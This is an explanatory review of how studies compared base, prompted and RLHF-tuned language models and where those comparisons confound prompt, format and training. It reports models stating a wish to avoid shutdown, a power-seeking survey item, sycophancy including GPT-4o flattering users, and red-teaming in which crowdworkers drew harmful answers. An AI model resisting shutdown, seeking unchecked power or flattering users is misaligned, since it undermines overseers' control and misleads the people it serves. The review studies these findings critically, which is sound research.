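# Methodological pitfalls in comparing base, prompted and RLHF-tuned language models

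## What did the early studies compare, and what did they conclude?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and turn down dangerous requests. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the method's flaws and described it as the primary way of tuning language models before release.

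In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI ran a few comparisons between models with and without RLHF. In some of them, a prompt designed to elicit good behavior replaced the training. People still cite the results as facts about how RLHF affects toxicity, resistance to attack and models' stated preferences. The results support those claims only if the models differed in nothing but RLHF, and they often differed in other ways too.

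### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights (often billions of numbers), so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To generate text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model with only this training is a base model.

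A base model continues text, and the text after a question is not always an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a hand-picked example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, to write a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, presumably because exercises on the web tend to come in lists. A version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF started telling the story.

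The easiest remedy is to change the text the model has to continue, which leaves its weights unchanged. If several conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant come before the user's question, a likely continuation is another answer in the same manner. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) did this with fourteen example conversations, the "HHH prompt", named after the qualities they wanted in an assistant (helpful, honest and harmless). A prompted model is a base model with the HHH prompt before the user's message.

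A long prompt takes up room in the limited stretch of text that a model can read at once. Askell and colleagues therefore also trained the prompt's effect into the weights, a technique they called context distillation. They fine-tuned the model (that is, trained an existing model further) until its probabilities without the prompt came close to its earlier probabilities with the prompt. The quantity this training pushes down is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

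L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) ), where D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

In the formula, p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt, X is the text that follows, and p_θ is the model being trained. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Researchers use the same measure in reinforcement learning to track how far a model has moved from its initial version.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them by training with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for their labelling work and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

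People generally find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and the next stage exploits that. Annotators see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A second network, the preference model (many papers call it a reward model), learns to give any answer a score, with higher scores for the answers people chose. In the version that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the difference between two scores gives a predicted probability:

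P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r is the score. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win, and an answer one point ahead should win about 73 percent of the time. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change these odds. A higher harmlessness score means a less harmful answer.

Rejection sampling uses the preference model without changing the language model's weights. The language model drafts several answers, and the system keeps those with the highest scores. Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt, the preference model scores the answer, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with some penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Each update is an RL step, and papers often use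 the number of steps as a rough measure of how much RLHF a model has had.

The recipe varies widely between laboratories. Ouyang and colleagues ran SFT, then reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues had no supervised stage and started reinforcement learning from a context-distilled model. Newer pipelines add other steps. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family. Its main versions go through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of answers with no separate preference model), then reinforcement learning with rewards based on whether a program can verify the answers. Olmo 3's developers publish checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, from every stage. The early studies seldom had a full set to compare.

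### Five studies and five conclusions

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic compared base, prompted and context-distilled models, none of them trained with RLHF, at sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They tested how often each model favoured the better of two answers, how toxic its text was and which models people liked talking to.

At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3, GPT-3 prompted with examples, a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model and RLHF models called InstructGPT, at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They mainly measured which model's answers the contractors preferred. Of the five studies, this one comes closest to an ideal comparison because it measures the effects of the prompt, the supervised stage and the reinforcement learning separately.

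Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, compared context-distilled models with RLHF models across the same range of sizes that Askell and colleagues used. Crowdworkers either asked the models for help or tried to provoke harmful answers. The researchers also evaluated base and RLHF models on standard language tests.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) focused on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. In their study, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts on Anthropic's models. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters and were of four kinds: a plain language model, a prompted model, a prompted model with rejection sampling, and an RLHF model. The plain language model was a base model prompted with one example conversation, because without an example it would probably not have kept to the form of a dialogue.

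Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used a language model to write much of their test and gave the questions to Anthropic models that varied in size and in amount of RLHF. The largest had 52 billion parameters, according to *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). According to a later audit, *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, the part of the test about risks from advanced AI has 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, and people wrote about a third of the questions. One question asks whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without people double-checking. If the model picks the option to start today, the test counts that as an inclination to seek power. Such an answer is a stated disposition, meaning what a model says it wants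 or would do.

Four of the five studies come from one company, and three of those (Askell et al., Bai et al. and Ganguli et al.) used the same family of pretrained models. Agreement among these three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be, because a quirk in those models would show up in all three. Five conclusions from this work have lasted.

1. A good prompt makes a model safer. Askell and colleagues found less toxic text from prompted models and called a simple prompt "a workable baseline for alignment". A year later Ganguli and colleagues found prompted models no harder to attack than plain ones, and remarked on the inconsistency themselves.

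2. RLHF models grow harder to attack as they get larger, while other models do not. This is the headline result of Ganguli and colleagues, and it rests on the harmlessness score. It concerns the trend with size. Models with rejection sampling were hard to attack at every size.

3. Sycophancy grows with size and is present before any RLHF. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or give way to the user. The finding comes from Perez and colleagues, and later papers don't describe it in the same way. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, report it as showing that large pretrained models already agreed with the user's opinion and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Casper and colleagues write that RLHF did not solve the problem and could amplify it in some cases. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy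 in large language models* has RLHF increasing it.

4. More RLHF makes models express more desire to avoid shutdown. This too comes from Perez and colleagues, as *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises them, and it concerns answers to a questionnaire.

5. RLHF narrows a model's outputs. Bai and colleagues observed that models tuned by reinforcement learning typically have "much narrower, lower-entropy output distributions", meaning that they put most of their probability on few continuations. They mentioned it mainly as a nuisance for testing, because a rigidly formatted test may offer only answers that the tuned model would hardly ever write.

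### How a comparison can mislead

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training makes a model more likely to deny that it has feelings. She gives a base model the question as plain text. She gives the trained model the same question inside its chat template, the markers that show a chat model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. The trained model denies having feelings more often. Training may be the reason, but so may the template, and she can't determine which by comparing the two results. The template is a confound, meaning a difference between the models, other than the training under study, that could explain the result.

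In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) ran nearly the same experiment but added the missing condition. He compared eight small open base models with their tuned versions, counting how often each model answered questions about itself with a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI".

| Model | Input | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Plain text | 12% |
| Tuned | Plain text | 36% |
| Tuned | Chat template | 53% |

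Adding the template without changing the weights accounts for 17 of the 41 points between the first and last rows, as the middle row shows. Training accounts for the other 24 with the format held fixed, which is still a large effect. A reader who saw only the first and last rows would attribute all 41 points to training.

Even this design has a gap, because no base model received the template. Some base models may be unable to handle one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, produced gibberish when given input in chat format. The researchers therefore used plain text for the base model and chat format for the tuned one, and they acknowledge that their comparison mixes the effects of format and tuning. They suggest giving the base model a few examples in a matching question-and-answer form, which is close to what Ganguli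 and colleagues did with their plain language model. But those examples are also a prompt and may change how the model behaves.

The effect of training can also depend on the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when both were told to be respectful, but about as toxic when neither was. A single figure for the effect of RLHF on toxicity would be wrong in at least one of those settings.

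### What depends on the answers

A developer who wants a safer chatbot can write a prompt in little time, whereas RLHF needs people to make tens of thousands of comparisons, and more computing as well. For the largest GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues report that SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations a second, kept up for a day), RLHF took 60, and the original pretraining took 3,640. RLHF therefore used about twelve times as much compute as SFT, but less than 2% as much as pretraining. A small developer could reasonably rely on a prompt alone if it gave the same protection as RLHF, but doing so would be a mistake if the prompt lowered toxicity scores and did nothing against a determined attacker.

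How best to reduce sycophancy depends on what causes it. Yao and colleagues note that work on reducing it often assumes that preference training is the cause, and subtracts a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a version of RLHF that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level in the base model. This is sensible if the base model has little sycophancy, but if large base models are already sycophantic, as the third conclusion holds, the method leaves their existing sycophancy in place.

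OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when users complained that an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flattered them. As *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts, the company traced the change to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened the influence of other reward signals. It restored an earlier version within days and began work on a fix. OpenAI could compare the update with the version before it, a much more controlled comparison than one between a base model and a finished assistant.

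The fourth conclusion, if true, would be the most awkward for developers, because the training they rely on for safety would be adding a safety problem. Casper and colleagues list a stated wish not to be shut down among the failings of models with RLHF. A developer who took that at face value might cut back on RLHF because of how some models answered a questionnaire, and so lose whatever protection it offers against attack.

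## How does a helpful, honest and harmless prompt compare with safety training?

In Anthropic's two studies of the HHH prompt, it lowered toxicity in 2021 but made no clear difference when crowdworkers attacked the models in 2022. Both studies used the same family of pretrained models, so the results probably differ because of how the researchers ran the tests. The tests differed in more ways than the researchers mention in their explanation, including in what they counted as a model without the prompt.

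### The prompt and its distilled version

The HHH prompt is about 4,600 words long and contains fourteen invented conversations. Two of the researchers wrote these ad hoc, before they had built any of the tests, and did not try to optimise the prompt for a good score. The assistant in the conversations is polite and accurate, but it never has to refuse a dangerous request or resist manipulation.

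Askell and colleagues nonetheless saw prompted models avoid harmful behavior. The models also did better on about fifty test items that required favoring the less harmful of two answers. The researchers attributed this to the assistant's "personality", which a model picks up from the examples and carries into situations they don't cover. This is plausible because the model predicts text, and instructions for poisoning someone are an unlikely continuation after fourteen examples of a courteous and careful assistant.

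Context distillation trains a model to make the same predictions without the prompt that it made with it. Fine-tuning on the prompt's fourteen conversations would be simpler, but it has a different effect, which Askell and colleagues illustrate with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its context gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list instead learns to produce documents like it, which start at 1. It will continue a count already in its context, but however long the training lasts, it never learns to start with 64 when the context is empty. A distilled model should start with 64, because it is trained to match the probabilities the original model gave after reading the list.

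For the HHH prompt, the researchers placed the fourteen conversations before passages of text, half of them ordinary pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model over these passages and stored its fifty highest probabilities for each next token. All other tokens went into one remainder, so the loss for each token compares 51 pairs of numbers:

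loss = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ) + q_rest log(q_rest / p_rest), with i running from 1 to 50

Here q stands for the stored probabilities of the prompted 52B model and p for those of the model in training. The researchers used the same stored probabilities for every size. Small distilled models were therefore trained to imitate a much larger model, while small prompted models had only their own abilities, which confounds any comparison of the two methods at small sizes. At 13B and 52B, contractors who chatted with both the prompted and distilled versions preferred the prompted one about 53 percent of the time.

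### The toxicity test of 2021

RealToxicityPrompts is a public collection of about 100,000 sentence openings, each labeled toxic or non-toxic. Askell and colleagues drew 500 of each kind at random. Every model continued each of these openings 25 times, for up to 20 tokens. An automatic detector then scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared the average scores. Detectors of this kind have known biases.

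Without the HHH prompt, toxicity rose with model size after both kinds of opening. With the prompt, it appeared to fall as models grew. After toxic openings, the large reductions appeared only in models with about 12 billion parameters or more. When the researchers scored only the most toxic of the 25 continuations for each toxic opening, the smaller models looked more toxic with the prompt than without it. Distilled models scored about the same as prompted ones.

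The two groups of models received different inputs, however. A model without the prompt got only the opening of a sentence. For the prompted and distilled models, the researchers put that opening inside a short exchange in which the user asks for help finishing the sentence with something "non-toxic", and the assistant agrees and begins a "non-harmful" completion. A prompted model thus had the fourteen conversations, an explicit request to avoid toxicity and the first words of a compliant answer. No condition in the test had the conversations without the request, or the request without the conversations, so the measured reduction can be attributed only to the combination.

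The researchers did catch a similar problem in the same test. After finishing the sentence, the models tended to write the user's reply as well, usually a cheerful thank-you. These replies lowered the toxicity scores by more than the prompt or the distillation did, so the researchers blocked the models from writing them.

### The red-teaming study of 2022

In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, crowdworkers attacked plain, prompted, rejection-sampling and RLHF models, each at three sizes. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had. Each worker wrote a plan of attack, then talked to the model, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the model gave two answers, and the worker chose the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers also used a preference model to score the assistant's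 answers for harmlessness and kept the lowest score from each conversation.

The workers' own ratings showed no discernible difference between the plain and prompted models. The harmlessness scores were also close, except at 52 billion parameters, where the plain model was rated less harmful than the prompted one. The same workers had far more trouble getting harmful responses from the models that used rejection sampling, which shows that the test could detect a safety measure that worked.

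About fifty people made roughly 80 percent of the attacks, and some were much better at it than others. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that controlled for each worker's skill, how harmful the attack plan was and which platform supplied the worker, and their main results held.

Ganguli and colleagues found the result surprising given the 2021 test. They suggest that fixed sentence openings may be less adversarial than people attacking in conversation. A rough calculation shows how weak the prompt's effect in conversation would have to be for this explanation to hold. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, independently each time. Four turns with two answers each give an attacker eight chances, so an attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. Across all the models, workers reported success in about 35 percent of attacks, which implies a p of roughly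 5 percent. If the prompt halved p, the success rate would fall to about 19 percent. With more than a thousand attacks on each model, a drop of that size would be hard to miss.

Extra tries alone are therefore not enough to hide a useful amount of protection. The attackers would also have to have adapted, by rephrasing after a refusal or by steering the conversation to where the prompt's friendly tone had little influence, which is quite possible. That would mean the prompt protects against a fixed list of inputs, but most of this protection disappears when a person adapts to the model's replies.

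This explanation does not account well for the odd result at 52 billion parameters. If attackers defeat the prompt, the prompted model should do as badly as the plain one, but there is no obvious reason for it to do worse. The 2021 test also found that the prompt helped large models most. The prompt may have backfired by giving a large model fourteen examples of an assistant doing what people ask, but then the workers should have noticed that the prompted model was easier to provoke, and their ratings show no such gap.

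The scoring is a more likely cause. Ganguli and colleagues trained the preference model on attacks against the prompted 52B model, which is why they collected 17,739 of those and only 1,414 against the plain model of that size. Because the preference model was trained on thousands of the prompted model's bad answers, it may have scored them lower than unfamiliar bad answers. With such unequal numbers, workers may also have attacked the two models at different stages of data collection, which lasted from November 2021 to June 2022, and the statistical checks did not include the date. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the HHH prompt does harm. The finding of no difference is stronger because it also appears in the workers' ratings.

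### Other differences between the two tests

| | Toxicity test, 2021 | Red teaming, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the HHH prompt | No prompt at all | One example conversation |
| Model with the HHH prompt | Also asked for a "non-toxic" completion | No such request built into the test |
| Input | 1,000 fixed sentence openings | People attacking in conversation |
| What was scored | Toxic language | Harm of any kind |
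| Effect of the prompt | Lower toxicity, most clearly in large models | No clear effect |

The plain language model in the first row may matter as much as the attackers do, because it also had an example conversation in its prompt. The red-teaming study therefore compared one conversation with fourteen. Askell and colleagues had made nearly the same comparison a year earlier, when contractors talked to models with the full HHH prompt and with a single example, and chose the more helpful and honest answers. They picked the single-example model 44 percent of the time at 13 billion parameters and 47 percent at 52 billion, where 50 percent would be a tie. The two prompts were hard to tell apart even when nobody was attacking. Strictly, Ganguli and colleagues found that a longer prompt of the same kind gave no measurable extra protection. Their study can't settle whether a model with a prompt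 is safer than one without, because it didn't test a base model with no prompt.

The two tests also covered different kinds of harm. Crowdworkers often tried to draw out hate speech, which a toxicity detector would catch, but they also asked for help with lying and cheating, and these attacks succeeded comparatively often. Polite advice on how to cheat would get a low toxicity score. A prompt that makes a model more polite could therefore do very well in the first test and poorly in the second, even if the attackers did not persist.

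### The same models under three instructions

OpenAI's InstructGPT study gave base and trained models the same instructions, which the 2021 test at Anthropic did not. The researchers took 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and had the models complete them under three conditions: with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language". Perspective, a widely used automatic scorer, rated the results. These are the average scores for the models with 175 billion parameters, where higher means more toxic:

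| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT (RLHF) | InstructGPT minus GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 | +0.003 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 | −0.037 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 | +0.115 |

Someone who ran only the first condition would conclude that RLHF has no effect on toxicity. From the second alone, they would think that RLHF reduces toxicity, and from the third alone, that it greatly increases it. The gap in the third condition is even wider at 6 billion parameters, where InstructGPT scores 0.512 and GPT-3 scores 0.261. Human raters judged the three large models with no instruction and with the respectful instruction, and their ratings confirmed the pattern in those two conditions.

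The respectful instruction did not change GPT-3's score and lowered InstructGPT's by 0.038. The offensive instruction raised GPT-3's score by 0.054 and InstructGPT's by 0.166. RLHF had made the model more responsive to both kinds of instruction, as OpenAI intended, since its labellers put helpfulness to the user first when they judged answers for training. The effect of training therefore depends on the prompt, which statisticians call an interaction. Here the interaction is large enough to reverse which model scores higher, so no single prompt can rank the two.

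The SFT model scored lower than InstructGPT in two of the three conditions and almost the same in the other, so on these figures alone it looks like the safest of the three models. But raters liked its continuations least and found that they followed on poorly from the openings. The researchers suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate text, which would contain little that could raise its score.

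The respectful instruction did not lower GPT-3's toxicity, which suggests that the request for a "non-toxic" completion in Anthropic's test would not have accounted for the lower toxicity on its own. But a base model may well be more likely to follow such a request after fourteen conversations in which an assistant does as people ask. The HHH prompt could have worked largely by making the request effective. In that case, the prompt would help less when nobody asks for non-toxic text, and the crowdworkers in 2022 were asking for harmful text.

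### A fair opponent or a weak one?

There are good reasons to compare an RLHF model with a prompted one. A base model with no prompt may fail to answer, and a researcher who uses one as the baseline credits RLHF with teaching the model what a conversation looks like. Prompting is also the cheaper method that a developer would otherwise use, so the comparison shows how much safety, if any, the developer gains from the extra expense of RLHF.

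How much that difference means depends on how good the prompt is, because a poor prompt makes training look better by comparison. The HHH prompt was a first attempt that contained no refusals, while the safety-trained models in the red-teaming study used a preference model trained on thousands of attacks. The study shows that this prompt did not protect the models, but it is much weaker evidence about what prompting in general can achieve.

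OpenAI put more effort into the prompt. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 looking for good text to put before the user's request, and then kept the version that led GPT-3 to the highest preference-model scores. Labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time when GPT-3 had no added text, and 71 percent of the time when it had the chosen text. Under the formula that converts score differences into win rates, those figures correspond to leads of about 1.7 and 0.9 points, so the added text closed roughly half of the gap. The comparison measured general quality rather than safety, but it suggests how much a little work on the prompt can improve a baseline.

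Later researchers wrote prompts that do include a refusal. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced the best known of them, URIAL, which puts a general instruction and a few carefully styled examples before the user's question. The standard version has three examples, one of which deals with safety. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) reports that replacing URIAL's examples with ones written by GPT-4 improved the model's answers on most measures but lowered the safety score by 1.11 points. The researchers suspect that the wording of the original safety example made the difference, because it leads the model to refuse clearly and then offer sensible suggestions. If they are right, the HHH prompt lacked what matters most for safety, an example of such a refusal.

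The most useful recent comparison comes from Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They put the harmful requests of a test called AdvBench to several versions of Meta's Llama 2:

| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful answers, 7B | Harmful answers, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 66% | 80% |
| Base with URIAL | 7% | 5% |
| Base fine-tuned on LIMA | 84% | 82% |
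| Chat version | 0% | 0% |

On safety, a short prompt achieved most of what Meta's tuning did. Fine-tuning on LIMA, a small set of good example answers, made the models slightly more harmful than before. A prompt that shows a refusal therefore worked better than training that was not aimed at safety, so knowing whether a model was trained or prompted doesn't reliably show how safe it is. On other abilities, the prompt was a much weaker substitute for tuning. The 7B base model solved 4 percent of a set of school mathematics problems and 5 percent with the URIAL prompt, while the chat version solved 23 percent. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) likewise found that tuned models mostly outperformed URIAL at following instructions.

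Chen and colleagues also found that the base and chat models differ most in about the first ten tokens of an answer. They then retrained only the base model's last layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token, to imitate the chat model. This reduced harmful answers to zero. A model's response to a direct harmful request evidently depends a lot on how the answer begins, and a prompt with one example of a refusal can supply a suitable beginning.

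AdvBench, though, is a fixed list, as RealToxicityPrompts was, so it doesn't test what happens when an attacker meets a refusal and tries another approach. URIAL's good result comes from this kind of test. The HHH prompt also did well on a fixed list, but then failed against live attackers.

Stage-by-stage studies can measure the effect of training more finely, but they don't show whether prompting would work as well. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve checkpoints of the 7B version of Olmo 3. On a set of harmful requests called SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe answers was 39.0 percent for the base model, 3.0 percent after SFT for the ordinary chat version, and 3.9 percent at the end of reinforcement learning. All of the improvement came by the end of SFT. The DPO stage that followed raised the share, and reinforcement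 learning only partly reversed the increase. But URIAL cut Llama 2's harmful answers by an even larger margin, so Olmo 3's 36-point drop doesn't prove that the weights had to change. Testing that would require running the base checkpoint on the same requests with a prompt as good as URIAL.

*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that one recent Qwen base model already refused 97.5 percent of direct harmful requests before any alignment training, compared with 47.5 percent for a LLaMA model and 29.5 percent for a Ministral model. Neither a prompt nor RLHF could improve the Qwen model much on such a test.

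Measurements inside the networks provide some evidence that tuning does more than change the format. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six models on the same plain text, measuring how strongly the MLP (feed-forward) layers pushed each model's internal state towards refusal. The push was stronger in the tuned version of all six. The prompt format can't explain the difference, since both versions read the same input. Researchers have yet to show how much this stronger push helps a tuned model resist a person who keeps trying, compared with a base model given a prompt written to make it refuse.

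## Were the models called "base" and "RLHF" really what the labels said?

In the red-teaming study, Ganguli and colleagues gave the plain models a single example conversation but started the RLHF models from prompted ones. The gap between them therefore reflects the HHH prompt as well as reinforcement learning. Attributing the whole gap to RLHF is probably a small error here, since the prompt made no clear difference to the attackers. The starting model matters more in other comparisons, and one well-known result was mislabeled for months.

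### What counts as zero training?

"Prompted" is a loose term in the red-teaming study, because Ganguli and colleagues also used context-distilled variants, whose weights differ from the base model's. They refer to Bai and colleagues for the details of the reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues describe context-distilled models as the "initial snapshots of all RLHF models", so a model with zero RL steps in that work already behaves like a polite assistant.

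This baseline is right for measuring what reinforcement learning added, but not for measuring the full difference between a base model and a finished assistant. Bai and colleagues used both kinds of baseline, and in their programming tests the "base" models were language models they had already fine-tuned on Python code. RLHF improved the largest of these models, but a prompt with a couple of code examples improved it slightly more.

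Perez and colleagues reported that large models were sycophantic at zero RL steps. These zero-step models were base models. The paper equates zero steps with pretrained models, and Ethan Perez, its first author, confirmed that the study used no context distillation. A reader on a discussion forum had suggested that the zero-step model was distilled, because the paper described its RLHF as following Bai and colleagues. Distillation would have made the result much less surprising, because the sycophancy could have come from fourteen examples of an obliging assistant.

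The base models did have a minimal prompt, in which the question followed a label for a human speaker and the model wrote what came after a label for an assistant. Perez argued that such a sparse prompt doesn't specify the assistant's character, and that the result is an average over the characters the model might produce. He also conceded that one prompt was not conclusive, and that the paper could have attributed the behavior to the base model together with this prompt. Even the two labels carry some information, since an assistant talking to a "human" is presumably a machine.

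More generally, what a base model writes can't always be treated as its answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks include wrong answers for teaching purposes. A base model might continue a multiple-choice question with option C and then explain why C is wrong. They discuss reasoning tests, but the same caution applies to questions about what a model wants. The zero-step results show which option a base model tends to write in this format, but that isn't enough to establish a preference.

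### A model without RLHF

In 2022 a researcher writing as janus, then at the company Conjecture, published a post titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", later renamed *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Mode collapse here means that a model puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI offered as an instruction-following model.

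When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same noncommittal answer every time, with many tokens above 99 percent probability. When janus changed a sentence partway through the answer, the model usually adapted to the change and then returned to the same conclusion. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Other wordings of the prompt produced other favored numbers, with probabilities from about 10 to 70 percent.

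Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token, did not restore the variety. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense. The narrowing was therefore not just equivalent to sampling at a low temperature.

After attributing the model's oddities to RLHF, janus learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. The explanation had seemed natural because pretraining rewards a model for spreading its probability over everything that could plausibly come next, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for finding outputs that score well. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus recalls discussing the model's oddities "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting.

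The mistake was easy to make. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described RLHF as the core technique behind the InstructGPT models and announced that these were now the default for its customers. A footnote added that the deployed versions used a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI explained the difference later that year in an index of its models. A 2025 forum thread, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF*, accuses the company of deceit. One reply disputes that OpenAI explicitly lied, but agrees that the announcement was easy to misread and that OpenAI as an organization did little to correct the impression.

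The post also used the wrong base model. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a newer model than davinci, so the two models in the comparison differed in their pretraining too.

| Model | What OpenAI had done |
|---|---|
| davinci | Pretraining only (GPT-3) |
| code-davinci-002 | Pretraining only (GPT-3.5) |
| text-davinci-002 | Fine-tuned code-davinci-002 on human-written answers and on model answers rated 7 out of 7 |
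| text-davinci-003 | Trained a model from the code-davinci-002 line by reinforcement learning against a preference model |

Some researchers would still call the method behind text-davinci-002 a form of reinforcement learning. If a model writes answers, people rate them, and the model then trains only on those with the top rating, the update matches that of a simple reinforcement learning algorithm with a reward of 1 for a top rating and 0 otherwise. This holds only if the model being trained wrote the answers. Jan Leike, a co-author of OpenAI's announcement, said that the answers used for text-davinci-002 came from "a mix of previously trained models". OpenAI did not say how it had trained those models. If some were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned its narrow habits from them, which would make RLHF an indirect cause.

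### Did RLHF narrow the outputs?

The release of text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF, allowed a more direct test. A second post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), compared it with text-davinci-002 and a base model. The post first used davinci as the base model, but switched to code-davinci-002 after commenters pointed out the error.

The comparison used entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability widely:

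H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A model that gives the 101 integers from 0 to 100 equal chances has an entropy of 6.7 bits. If it gives the number 97 a 70 percent chance and divides the rest evenly among the other integers, the entropy is 2.9 bits.

The RLHF model did not settle on 97. The base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the other models' across four prompts. The second post also revisited a story that janus had found suspicious because text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator walk out. davinci did much the same in six of ten continuations, but the temperature was only 0.3, and a low temperature makes any model more repetitive.

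This is good evidence against the claim that RLHF always narrows outputs and supervised training does not, but weaker evidence that RLHF has no such effect. Two of the four prompts imitated a programming session, and janus had already found that text-davinci-002 gave fairly varied numbers in that format. text-davinci-003 had probably been through supervised fine-tuning as well, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

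The post also gives a theoretical reason to expect less narrowing from RLHF, namely the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. How much protection this gives depends on the size of the penalty. If the starting model gives n outcomes equal chances, the divergence of a new distribution p from it is

D_KL(p ‖ uniform) = ln n − H(p), with H in natural units

If a model goes from giving 101 integers equal probability to always choosing one of them, the divergence is ln 101, or about 4.6. Bai and colleagues multiplied the divergence by 0.001 before subtracting it from the reward, so a total collapse would have reduced the reward by less than 0.005 preference-model points. A lead of one full point corresponds to winning 73 percent of comparisons. They said the penalty might be unnecessary, and it can't have done much to preserve variety.

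One commenter objected to measuring entropy one token at a time, citing an anecdote janus had retold about an OpenAI model that researchers had accidentally overtrained on a reward for positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model may have many possible next words at every point, and so normal entropy per token, even though every story ends the same way. The commenter had also found it much harder to change the kind of poetry text-davinci-003 wrote than the kind text-davinci-002 wrote.

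Karouzos and colleagues have since found this pattern in the 7B version of Olmo 3. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and used numerical representations of the text to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. In story writing, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think version, which reasons before it answers, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only wording would have concluded that training made the stories more diverse.

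Their results by stage, averaged over 15 tasks, give the change in diversity of meaning as a percentage of the base model's:

| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | Only stage | 93% |

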